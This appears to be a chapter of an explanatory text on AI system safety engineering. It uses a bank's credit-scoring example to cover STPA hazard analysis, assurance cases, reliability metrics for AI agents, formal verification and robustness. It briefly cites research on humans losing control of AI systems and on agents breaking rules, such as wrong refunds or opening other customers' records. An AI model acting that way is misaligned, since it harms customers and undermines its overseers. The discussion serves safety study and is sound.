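The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why someone might take an unsafe action, or why a correct action might have no effect. Managers might let the refusals continue because the default rate among the bank's borrowers barely changes. Before the change, 865 of every 1,000 applicants had fewer than three recorded debts, and 10 of them defaulted. After the change, 770 have fewer than three and the same 10 default, so the rate rises only from 1.2 to 1.3 percent. In another scenario, managers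 suspend refusals, but the bank's website runs a separate copy of the software, which keeps refusing people.

These scenarios suggest design requirements. The bank could pause automatic refusals after any change to a data feed until analysts have rechecked the model. It could also track the share of applicants with three or more recorded debts, which jumps from 13.5 to 23 percent. A recession might cause a similar jump, so to tell the two causes apart, the bank could lend to a random tenth of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. That makes 230 loans per 10,000 applications. Nearly 70 of these borrowers would default if the model's predicted default rate of 30 percent were right, but in fact only about 40 would. To get this information, the bank would take losses on about 40 loans, and 190 reliable people would get credit.

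Assigning requirements in this way restores some separability, because the data engineers, the analysts and the managers can each carry out and check their own duty independently, provided the diagram is right. But the example is easier than a real case because the fault is already known. A real analyst would have to think of the store cards before anyone changed the feed, and would have many other scenarios to consider.

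### Six lessons from disasters

Kroll and colleagues study past disasters to see what organisations that build AI could learn, and list six "unlearned lessons". Organisations underestimate risk. Their incentives lead them to neglect safety. Constant rushing uses up safety margins. Employees learn not to pass on bad news. Safe components do not guarantee a safe system. Designers leave operators to make difficult decisions and take the blame for them.

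They use Boeing's 737 MAX as their example of incentives. Under business pressure, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well in the KC-46, a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the MAX, and Boeing did not explain important differences to pilots. Fatal crashes followed. The case also resembles the ultrasound case, because people relied on evidence from one machine when they used another.

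Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the suppression of bad news. Its risk department ran a stress test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates could hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model in response. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. In STPA terms, the bank had the right feedback but made its process model worse in response to it.

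Kroll and colleagues draw several lessons from Chernobyl. Soviet leaders demanded faster reactor construction, and the industry ignored design flaws. Managers delayed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas, and the late shift on the night of the accident did not recognise the dangerous condition that resulted. Kroll and colleagues also cite Chernobyl as a case in which the components operated as their designers had imagined, but this depends on what counts as a failure. The reactor's control rods could briefly increase its power when operators inserted them to shut it down, which an analyst could call either a defect or a part working as designed.

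Cases like these are good evidence for some of the lessons and weak evidence for others. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that safe components always make a safe system, and the Warsaw crash provides one. To test a claim about causes, researchers must also study organisations that had no disaster. If 90 of 100 organisations rush their work and rushing has no effect on safety, about 90 percent of disasters will still happen at organisations that rush.

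*Unsafe at any AUC* comes closest to a comparison in its discussion of the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which controls the quality of work on submarine hulls. Kroll and colleagues count only one submarine lost since the programme began, the *USS Scorpion*, which had returned to service after the Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul. The case is suggestive, but it involves only one submarine, and experts still dispute why it sank.

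Case studies also benefit from hindsight. Investigators know after a collapse which warning was right, but a risk department may issue dozens of warnings beforehand, and managers who acted on all of them would have little time for other work. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in all research on reducing risk, that the absence of observed problems does not prove there are none. The bank can therefore learn from case studies which scenarios to consider, but not how likely each one is or which precaution would do the most good.

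### Evidence from using the method

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three uses of machine learning: a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system for controlling insulin doses, and platforms that generate images from text. They identified 14 losses, ranging from the death of a baby to a loss of creativity, and drew nine control diagrams.

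An audit of the sepsis alarm alone might find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still die because a doctor misread the alarm or trusted it too much. The alarm only informs doctors if the hospital lets them ignore it, but it effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it. Rismani and colleagues also found a type of loss scenario that traditional STPA does not usually consider, in which developers retrain a model or people put it to new uses, and the safeguards no longer fit.

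The three analyses took very different amounts of effort. For the sepsis system, the lead author held a preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published paper. The insulin analysis involved eight months of monthly meetings with two researchers, and the image platform analysis involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. Rismani and colleagues warn that analysts' values and assumptions affect the results, and suggest that several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists. Their study cannot show how closely such lists would agree. It shows that STPA can be used on AI systems, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

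Other papers have extended the method to new losses. *E-LENS* (2025) includes loss of fairness, which supports treating wrongful refusal as a loss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) considers how people could lose control of AI systems, and points out that each AI may operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint much like the bank's second one. The constraint requires the system to detect when a model becomes more capable than its safeguards allow for, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

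Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they developed the method themselves, and an independent experiment supports only part of their claim. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three teams to find safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each team used STPA on one system and two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), on the others. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. FMEA starts from each component and asks how it could fail and what would follow.

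| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but also took the longest, contrary to Leveson and Thomas's claim about cost. Per minute of work, the students found about 10 percent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA. Experienced analysts might be faster, since these students had little background in safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of true items a method finds. But the three figures add up to 100 percent, so each is only that method's share of everything the students wrote down. A team could raise its score by listing trivial requirements. Each method also had only three team reports, which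 is very little evidence for a general ranking.

There is even less evidence about whether analysts agree. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues note in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* that researchers have rarely tested whether systems-based accident analysis methods give consistent and correct results. When ergonomics researchers tested STPA and two similar risk assessment methods, they asked people to repeat their own analyses. People identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods showed only weak to moderate consistency and accuracy, with no statistically significant difference between them. Analyses by two different people would probably be even less consistent.

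Language models may reduce the effort. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them for the repetitive parts of the analysis. Current models can write loss scenarios much faster than a safety engineer can read them, so the shortage is likely to be of people who can tell which scenarios matter. A list of 2,000 scenarios would be of little use to the bank if its reviewers stopped before reaching the one about store cards.

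### Assurance cases

Developers need more than a hazard analysis to persuade a regulator that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In many industries, they present an assurance case, which is a structured argument that it is, with evidence for each claim. Engineers often call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

The bank's main claim might be that it rarely refuses people who would repay. One supporting claim would be that the model's estimates are accurate, with a test on old loan records as evidence. Another would be that loan officers correct mistakes in the middle cases, with a sample of their decisions as evidence. The argument also assumes, among other things, that applicants' debts reach the model in the same form as in the old records. Writing this down lets a critic challenge it, who might ask, for example, who would notice if that assumption stopped being true.

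But if nobody asks whether the bank's safety case still holds with the new data feed, the case becomes invalid even though its text hasn't changed. As the National Academies explain, a safety case depends on the system operating in conditions similar to those its designers considered. The bank's case would need an owner who checks the assumptions whenever the bank changes something, and who can stop the refusals.

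Kroll and colleagues think assurance cases usefully give critics a formal role, but they doubt this is enough. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent was not authentic. A critic also needs independence, information and influence over the decision. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned about launching in the cold, but NASA launched anyway.

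They worry more broadly that safety documents can become rituals. Developers now produce many kinds of documentation for data sets and models, but Kroll and colleagues find little research on whether it improves communication about risk in ways that make systems safer. The same doubt applies to assurance cases, because even if companies that write careful ones had fewer accidents, the reason might be that careful companies are more likely to write them. A more direct test would be to plant known faults in a set of systems and count how many of them reviewers find with and without an assurance case.

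### The problem of a pass mark

The National Academies' approach offers a pass mark, which a regulator might think a system view is too broad to give. Engineers estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, combine the two into a measure of risk, and call the system safe if the risk is below a level that society tolerates. STPA deliberately considers the worst case without estimating how likely it is. Kroll and colleagues report that Leveson considers such probabilities unknowable. They describe a safety claim as covering every foreseen state of the system and its environment, and add that evidence can refute such a claim but never establish it absolutely, which would mean the bank could never really pass an inspection.

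One reply is that the individual constraints can have pass marks even if the whole system has none. An inspector can change the data feed in a test copy of the bank's software and see whether automatic refusals stop. She can also check whether the bank considered the right scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

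*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) goes further and expresses social goals as numerical limits. One of its examples is a loan-approval system whose limits include |FNR₁ − FNR₂| ≤ ε. FNR is the false-negative rate, which for a lender is the share of good applicants it turns down. The subscripts stand for two groups of applicants, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A human reviews borderline cases, and the system logs overrides and appeals. An inspector could apply the FNR limit to the whole bank, including its loan officers, as long as the bank lent to enough randomly chosen applicants to learn how many of the people it refuses would have repaid.

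This reply works for dangers that someone has identified and can measure. It does not determine what ε should be, or how many bad loans the bank should accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. The National Academies' approach has the same difficulty, because engineers cannot calculate how much risk society should tolerate. The committee says that setting the level requires discussion with companies, regulators and the public. Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to think a system is safe because it passed. For example, the bank could meet every limit it had set and still refuse good customers for a reason that nobody had put in the diagram.

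## Reliability

A regulator who wants a pass mark for the bank could use reliability, which engineers have expressed as a number for decades. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts this definition in its guidance on managing AI risks. A claim that the bank's system is "99.9 percent reliable" therefore has no clear meaning until the bank specifies what counts as a failure, over what period or how many applications, and with what kind of data.

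The definition of a failure can completely change the measured failure rate. Suppose the bank counts a failure whenever its software returns a score that differs from the one the model's formula gives. The new data feed, which treats dormant store cards as debts, then causes no failures. If the bank instead counts a failure whenever it automatically refuses someone who would have repaid, the new feed raises the failure rate from 95 to 190 per thousand applications, even though the model is the same.

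Reliability differs from accuracy, validity and safety. Accuracy is how close a system's outputs come to the true values. With the new feed, the bank's model consistently returns 30 percent for a group whose true default rate is 17 percent, so it can be reliable by its specification and still inaccurate. A system is valid for a particular use if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of that use. A model that predicts very well who will miss a payment in the first month might still not be valid for deciding on five-year loans. Safety concerns harm, so a scoring service that crashes every afternoon and leaves the work to loan officers is unreliable but may hurt nobody. The Airbus software at Warsaw worked as specified and contributed to a fatal accident.

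### Failure rates

The basic measure is the failure rate, λ, the average number of failures per unit of time. If the server that runs the bank's model fails once every 1,000 hours on average, λ is 0.001 per hour, and the mean time between failures is 1/λ, or 1,000 hours. The probability that the server runs for a time *t* without failing is *R*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*). This gives 97.6 percent for a 24-hour day but only 37 percent for 1,000 hours, so a machine is more likely than not to fail before it reaches its mean time between failures.

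This formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, so a server that has run for a year is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. Physical equipment often fails more when it is new, because of manufacturing defects, and again when it wears out, so the assumption suits the years in between. Software fails when an input reaches a defect, not from wear, so its failure rate depends on the mix of inputs, which engineers call the operational profile. If the mix changes, which is one form of distribution shift, the failure rate can change suddenly.

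### Chains and backups

Reliability is a good candidate for a separable abstraction, like load in a bridge, because engineers can calculate the reliability of a whole system from that of its parts. Suppose the bank lets an AI agent prepare each application file. An agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task by itself in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. This one takes 20 steps, such as reading a payslip, looking up the employer and counting debts, and it gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the agent gets all 20 steps right with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. To get 99 percent of files right, it could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

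Assuming that errors in a chain like this are independent is often pessimistic. If all the errors fell on the same untidy 1 percent of files, the agent would get the other 99 percent completely right.

For backups, the same assumption makes a system look much safer than it is. Suppose two models inspect every payslip, each misses 3 percent of forgeries, and the bank investigates if either raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09 percent of forgeries. But suppose a tenth of each model's misses have a shared cause, such as a kind of forgery absent from both models' training data. Then both miss the same 0.3 percent of forgeries. Each misses another 2.7 percent independently, and these misses coincide for about 0.07 percent of forgeries. The total is about 0.37 percent, about four times the first figure. Adding a third model with the same weakness would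 only reduce it to about 0.30 percent.

Errors can also coincide without any common defect, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 6 in every 100 forgeries are professional work, and each model misses a random half of these, independently of the other model, but catches all the rest. Each model still misses 3 percent of forgeries overall. Both miss a quarter of the professional forgeries, or 1.5 percent of the total, which is about 17 times the rate expected if their errors were independent across all forgeries.

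Recent evidence on language models is consistent with this, though fairly thin. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgments with those of people in published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments, even though different companies make them. It concludes that difficulty depends largely on the task, and that switching to another model family is unlikely to help much. But it measures how well models match human judgments, not how often they get facts wrong.

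In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), six models attempted 85 visual problems that people find easy. The best model solved only 9 and another solved 3, so the six together solved at most 48, and all of them failed on at least 37. There was little overlap between the problems that different models solved, but a bank that used all six as backups for one another would still have had no protection on the problems that none of them solved. The forgery example would give a similar result if most of its cases were hard.

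Engineers try to reduce shared failures by making backups different from one another. One example is Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written the core of Lean's checker in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The bank could likewise pair a language model with a rule-based program, or with a phone call to the employer. But if both of its checks use the new data feed, both will count the dormant store cards, even if they work in different ways.

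### How much testing can show

Calculating the reliability of chains and backups requires a failure rate for each part, and the obvious way to find one is to test the part many times. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a system with that rate would pass them all only 5 percent of the time, which happens when *pn* is about 3. Showing a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion. If one of those trials failed, showing a rate below one in a billion would take about 4.7 billion trials in total.

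Aviation regulators set a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 300 years to demonstrate this. Aviation standards therefore also require engineers to state the operating conditions and provide other evidence about how they built and checked the software.

With 2,000 applications a month, the bank would need six weeks to show that its failure rate is below one in a thousand, and 125 years to show that it is below one in a million. Both figures assume that someone would notice every failure, which is reasonable for crashes but not for wrongful refusals, which the bank normally cannot see. The bank would also have to restart the count after any change that might affect the failure rate, such as a new model or data feed. It could test the system on billions of computer-generated applications, but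 the result would apply only to the kinds of application that the generator produces.

Testing can therefore establish the level of reliability a bank might accept for paperwork, but not, on its own, the level people expect of aircraft.

### The Princeton framework

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* why the classical definition does not transfer directly to AI agents. The definition requires a clear notion of failure, but an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. It also requires a known mix of demands, but an agent may meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Finally, it requires stated operating conditions, and these drift as software, data and users change. The classical measures suit the bank's scoring model better than the agent that prepares its files, because the model has a much narrower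 job.

The Princeton University group looked for features that standards in aviation, nuclear power, cars and other industries all treat as part of reliability. They settled on four and defined twelve measures for them.

| Dimension | What the measures cover | A failure by the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources | It accepts a payslip on one run and rejects the same payslip on the next |
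| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy survives faulty tools, new data formats and reworded instructions | A search times out, and it reports that the employer does not exist |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | It reports 90 percent confidence in files that are right only half the time |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the results are | It opens another customer's records |

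Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it solves half the time contributes 0. An agent that always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent that solves every task 80 percent of the time scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Both are right 80 percent of the time, but the bank could learn which files the consistent agent gets wrong and send those to a person.

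An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 under this formula, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. A small number of runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are, because an unstable agent will sometimes succeed on every run by luck. With five runs per task, the agent that solves each task 80 percent of the time would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

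The robustness measures are ratios. If an agent solves 80 percent of tasks normally and 72 percent when some of its tools return errors, its fault robustness is 0.9. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose an agent gets 70 percent of files right. If it reports 70 percent confidence in every file, it scores 0.79, even though its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which files to check. If it reports 95 percent for the files it got right and 30 percent for those it got wrong, it scores 0.97. Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability in one overall score but keep safety out of it, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

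They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, with agents that change bookings and issue refunds for an airline. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26. Each agent attempted each task five times. The group also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time.

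Over those two years of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the group reworded the instructions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found the same weakness by rephrasing questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The median model failed at least one rephrased version of 18 percent of the questions it had answered correctly in the original wording.

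Newer models' confidence matched their success rates more closely, though on GAIA it did not distinguish successes from failures any better. The newest models also broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would be a concern for a bank.

These results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is today. The group used only two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software, so another set-up could produce quite different scores. A language model judged the safety violations, and its judgments may be unreliable. The group switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words where it could, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus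 4.7, already have more capable successors.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models, including some of those successors, a much easier test. It had 544 elementary problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, arranged in families of one original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the problems correctly on a single try. With four tries, they succeeded at least once in every family. But when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86 percent. The best of them reached 92.4 percent. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

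Much of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If four independent answers each have a 97 percent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 88.5 percent. The lower figure therefore shows how a 3 percent error rate affects someone who needs several right answers in a row, not a separate defect that the single-try score missed.

The 86 percent also doesn't estimate how models do on everyday tasks, because the exam contains more traps than ordinary work would. Kelly and colleagues kept an original problem only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. A designer can probably learn more from where the errors occurred. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less there than with text. If the bank's agent reads photographs of payslips, this suggests checking the reading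 step before paying for more reasoning.

### Proof as an alternative to testing

A mathematical proof can cover every input of a given kind, including inputs that no tester would think to try. Proving security properties of software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved such properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

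Many of these libraries already had tests that feed in large numbers of generated inputs. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements, then proved that 239 library entry points would not crash under stated conditions. Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory.

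A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude to trust these results. Kleppmann (2025) had pointed out in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. An unreliable component can therefore produce a dependable result if a small, trustworthy one checks all its work.

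Proofs also make components easier to combine. A proof typically establishes that if a component's input meets one condition, its output will meet another. If each step's output condition guarantees the next step's input condition, a designer can join 20 such steps and the guarantee holds for the whole chain. Teams building a bridge use load in a similar way. Without such guarantees, a chain of 20 steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time succeeds only about 82 percent of the time, assuming the steps fail independently.

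But Anthropic states that each proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions specified in it. The current proofs apply to self-contained programs that do one thing at a time, on one family of processors (RISC-V), in a simplified mathematical model of the Linux operating system. If that model is wrong in some important way, many of the guarantees could fail together, another example of a shared cause. A program that never crashes may also give wrong answers. For example, an image decoder could turn a 3 on a payslip into an 8 without any memory error.

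Someone also has to decide what to prove. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that people must first write a formal specification of how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the hard part as proofs become easier to produce. The bank's engineers could prove that their software never automatically refuses an applicant who scores below 20 percent, and that it pauses refusals whenever someone registers a change to a data feed. But if whoever changed the feed forgot to register it, the bank could refuse good customers because of their store cards and both proofs would still hold. The software only reads the number of debts from a database, so no proof about its code can show that the clerks and the new feed were counting the same thing.

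### Whether better models will make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency is worth measuring separately from accuracy because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that there would be little point in doing so if models stopped making mistakes.

Their own formula suggests the objection has more force than that. An agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks on average must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 percent, so very accurate agents have little room to be inconsistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) also supports the objection. It had a weaker and a stronger model diagnose the root causes of faults, with three attempts at each case, and found that the stronger model's main advantage was reliability. The stronger model solved only 2 to 7 percentage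 points more cases at least once, but the share of cases solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36 percent with the weaker model to 7–8 percent with the stronger one.

But equally accurate models can differ a great deal when their accuracy is below 100%. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested twelve models on 226 questions about satellite images, three times each. Three of the models had nearly the same accuracy.

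| Model | Right answers over all runs | Questions right in all three runs | Questions right in one or two runs | Questions wrong in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 174 | 18 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 164 | 36 | 26 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 154 | 49 | 23 |

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these models, but DeepSeek Flash gave mixed results on nearly three times as many questions as GPT-6 Astra. Which model is preferable depends on how its answers are checked. Asking the same question several times would expose many of DeepSeek Flash's errors, because its answers would disagree. This would be less effective at exposing GPT-6 Astra's errors, more of which recur on every run. GPT-6 Astra would suit a bank that has a person check answers to the kinds of question the model is known to get wrong.

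Newer models are not always steadier either. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 varied more between runs than its predecessor, Opus 5, on one benchmark. On another, Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 recorded passes it examined did not stay in the same score band across five runs. Some decline is expected when researchers start from passes, because a few will have been lucky, but a buyer who sees only the recorded result cannot tell which passes those were.

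People also give better models harder work. An agent that makes one error in 100 steps completes a 20-step task 82 percent of the time. If its successor makes one error in 1,000 steps but the bank gives it 200-step tasks, it also completes them 82 percent of the time. Mistakes also increase with the number of decisions. At 99.9 percent accuracy, a bank with 2,000 applications a month makes two mistakes, while a provider that scores two million applications for many banks makes 2,000. If those banks all use the same model, every one of them may refuse a customer whom it scores wrongly.

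Rabanser and colleagues recommend demanding more reliability as an agent gains autonomy. A coding assistant that is right 90 percent of the time can be useful if a programmer reviews its work, but the same failure rate may be unacceptable in a system that acts alone. With a better model, the bank might decide it no longer needs loan officers in the middle cases. Suppose the present model wrongly refuses 2 percent of good applicants in those cases and the officers catch three-quarters of these mistakes, so the bank wrongly refuses 0.5 percent. If a new model wrongly refuses only 1 percent but the bank stops using the officers, wrongful refusals double from 0.5 to 1 percent.

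## Robustness

A reliability figure applies only under stated conditions, and the bank's conditions will change. Clerks mistype, recessions start, and forgers learn what the software checks. Robustness means keeping performance acceptable when conditions change within a stated range. A claim of robustness has to specify the changes and the tolerance, or how much worse performance may get. The National Academies' definition includes the range. It requires a learned component to perform accurately under "a known range of perturbations or disturbances in the input".

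Rabanser and colleagues count robustness as one part of an AI agent's reliability, but a system can otherwise be reliable without being robust, or the reverse. The bank's software could run for years without a failure on the clerks' records and then go wrong as soon as the data feed changes. Resilience concerns recovery after a failure, so a bank that notices the problem early is more resilient than one that notices late, even if their software is equally fragile. If staff notice the new feed's effect within a week and offer loans to the people it wrongly excluded, the harm is about 45 temporary refusals. After three months it is 570, and many of those customers will have gone elsewhere.

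### The worst case over a set

The usual mathematical form of robustness is a worst case. Let *f* be the bank's decision rule. A probability distribution *Q* describes how common each kind of applicant is and how often each kind repays. The expected loss *L*(*f*, *Q*) is the average cost of the rule's decisions when applicants come from *Q*. The designer chooses a set *U* of distributions that the system should withstand, and the worst-case loss is

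*W*(*f*, *U*) = max over *Q* in *U* of *L*(*f*, *Q*).

The rule is robust over *U* if *W* is within the tolerance. Adding distributions to *U* never lowers *W*, so a bank can make almost any system look robust by choosing a small enough *U*.

Before the bank changed its data feed, it refused the 135 of every 1,000 applicants who had three or more recorded debts and approved the rest. Of those refused, 40 would have defaulted, so the other 95 were wrongful refusals. The approvals included 10 bad loans. Suppose a bad loan costs 10 units and a wrongful refusal costs 1.

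| Set of changes | Bad loans | Wrongful refusals | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 95 | 195 |
| Clerks' random errors put up to 2 percent of applicants on the wrong side of the three-debt line | 10.6 | 110.2 | 216 |
| A recession raises defaults in both groups, at most doubling them | 20 | 55 | 255 |

With a tolerance of 230, the rule is robust to the clerks' errors but not to the recession. If defaults are multiplied by *k*, the loss is 135 + 60*k*, so the rule could withstand a milder recession in which defaults rose by up to 58 percent.

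The new data feed is in neither set. It leaves the number of bad loans at 10 but raises wrongful refusals to 190, for a loss of 290, which is more than the loss in the recession. A bank that had carefully tested its system against typing errors and recessions would have had no warning of this.

A rule can have a high worst-case loss and still be the best available. In the recession, 2.3 percent of applicants with fewer than three debts default, as do 59 percent of the others. The bank still does best to approve the first group and refuse the second, so no other rule based on this marker would bring the loss below 255. But with the new feed, the bank could bring the loss back to 195 by leaving out the dormant cards. To judge a system's robustness, an engineer needs to know how well the best available alternative would do in the same conditions.

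### Errors, shifts and attacks

Engineers use "robustness" to mean protection against three different things. An incidental perturbation is an accidental disturbance to individual inputs. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) mentions an eye-screening tool that received poor images because staff had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. In another of the paper's examples, a hospital was introducing a system to warn of deteriorating patients when it changed the sensitivity of its troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, so the results reached the model on a different scale. The ultrasound case was also a distribution shift. In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the disturbance to cause a particular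 mistake.

Random errors in 2 percent of records raise the bank's loss from 195 to 216. Now suppose the clerks make no errors but, of the 40 applicants who have three debts and would default, 20 hide one debt each. Again 2 percent of the records are wrong, but the bank now makes 30 bad loans and its loss is 395. Random errors mostly affect people who would repay, because most applicants would, whereas forgers are disproportionately people whose true records would count against them. A test with random errors is therefore very weak evidence of how the system would cope with an attack of the same size.

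The defences differ as well. A second clerk who re-entered every form would catch nearly all the typing errors, but both clerks would copy the same forged document. The bank could prevent the forgeries by getting its data directly from other lenders, but the dormant store cards got into its records through an automatic feed. Neither measure would help in a recession, when the recorded debts are correct but more people fail to pay them.

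The bank could also monitor applications for signs of a shift. This can detect a change in the mix of applicants, but it can miss a change in how applicants with given characteristics behave. Suppose two towns send the bank identical sets of applications. In one, 30 percent of people with three debts default, and in the other, 45 percent. The bank cannot learn from the applications which town has the higher default rate, however many it receives. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that more inputs without known outcomes cannot reveal which relationship between inputs and outcomes now holds. An analyst needs either some new outcomes or an assumption that limits how the relationship can change.

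The National Academies want learned components to detect inputs outside their competence, such as an X-ray that shows a new disease. They add that such detection assumes the training data vary in all the ways that matter, which nobody can check before deployment. Detection would probably not have helped the bank, because an applicant with three recorded debts looks ordinary.

### The Epic sepsis model

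Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, a US company that supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not. Guessing would score 0.5.

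University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an independent test that Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the university published in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, using a definition of sepsis close to the one US health agencies use. They did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

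Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. With an alert threshold score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so an alert was right 12 percent of the time. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. Doctors had already given many of the 843 patients timely antibiotics. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

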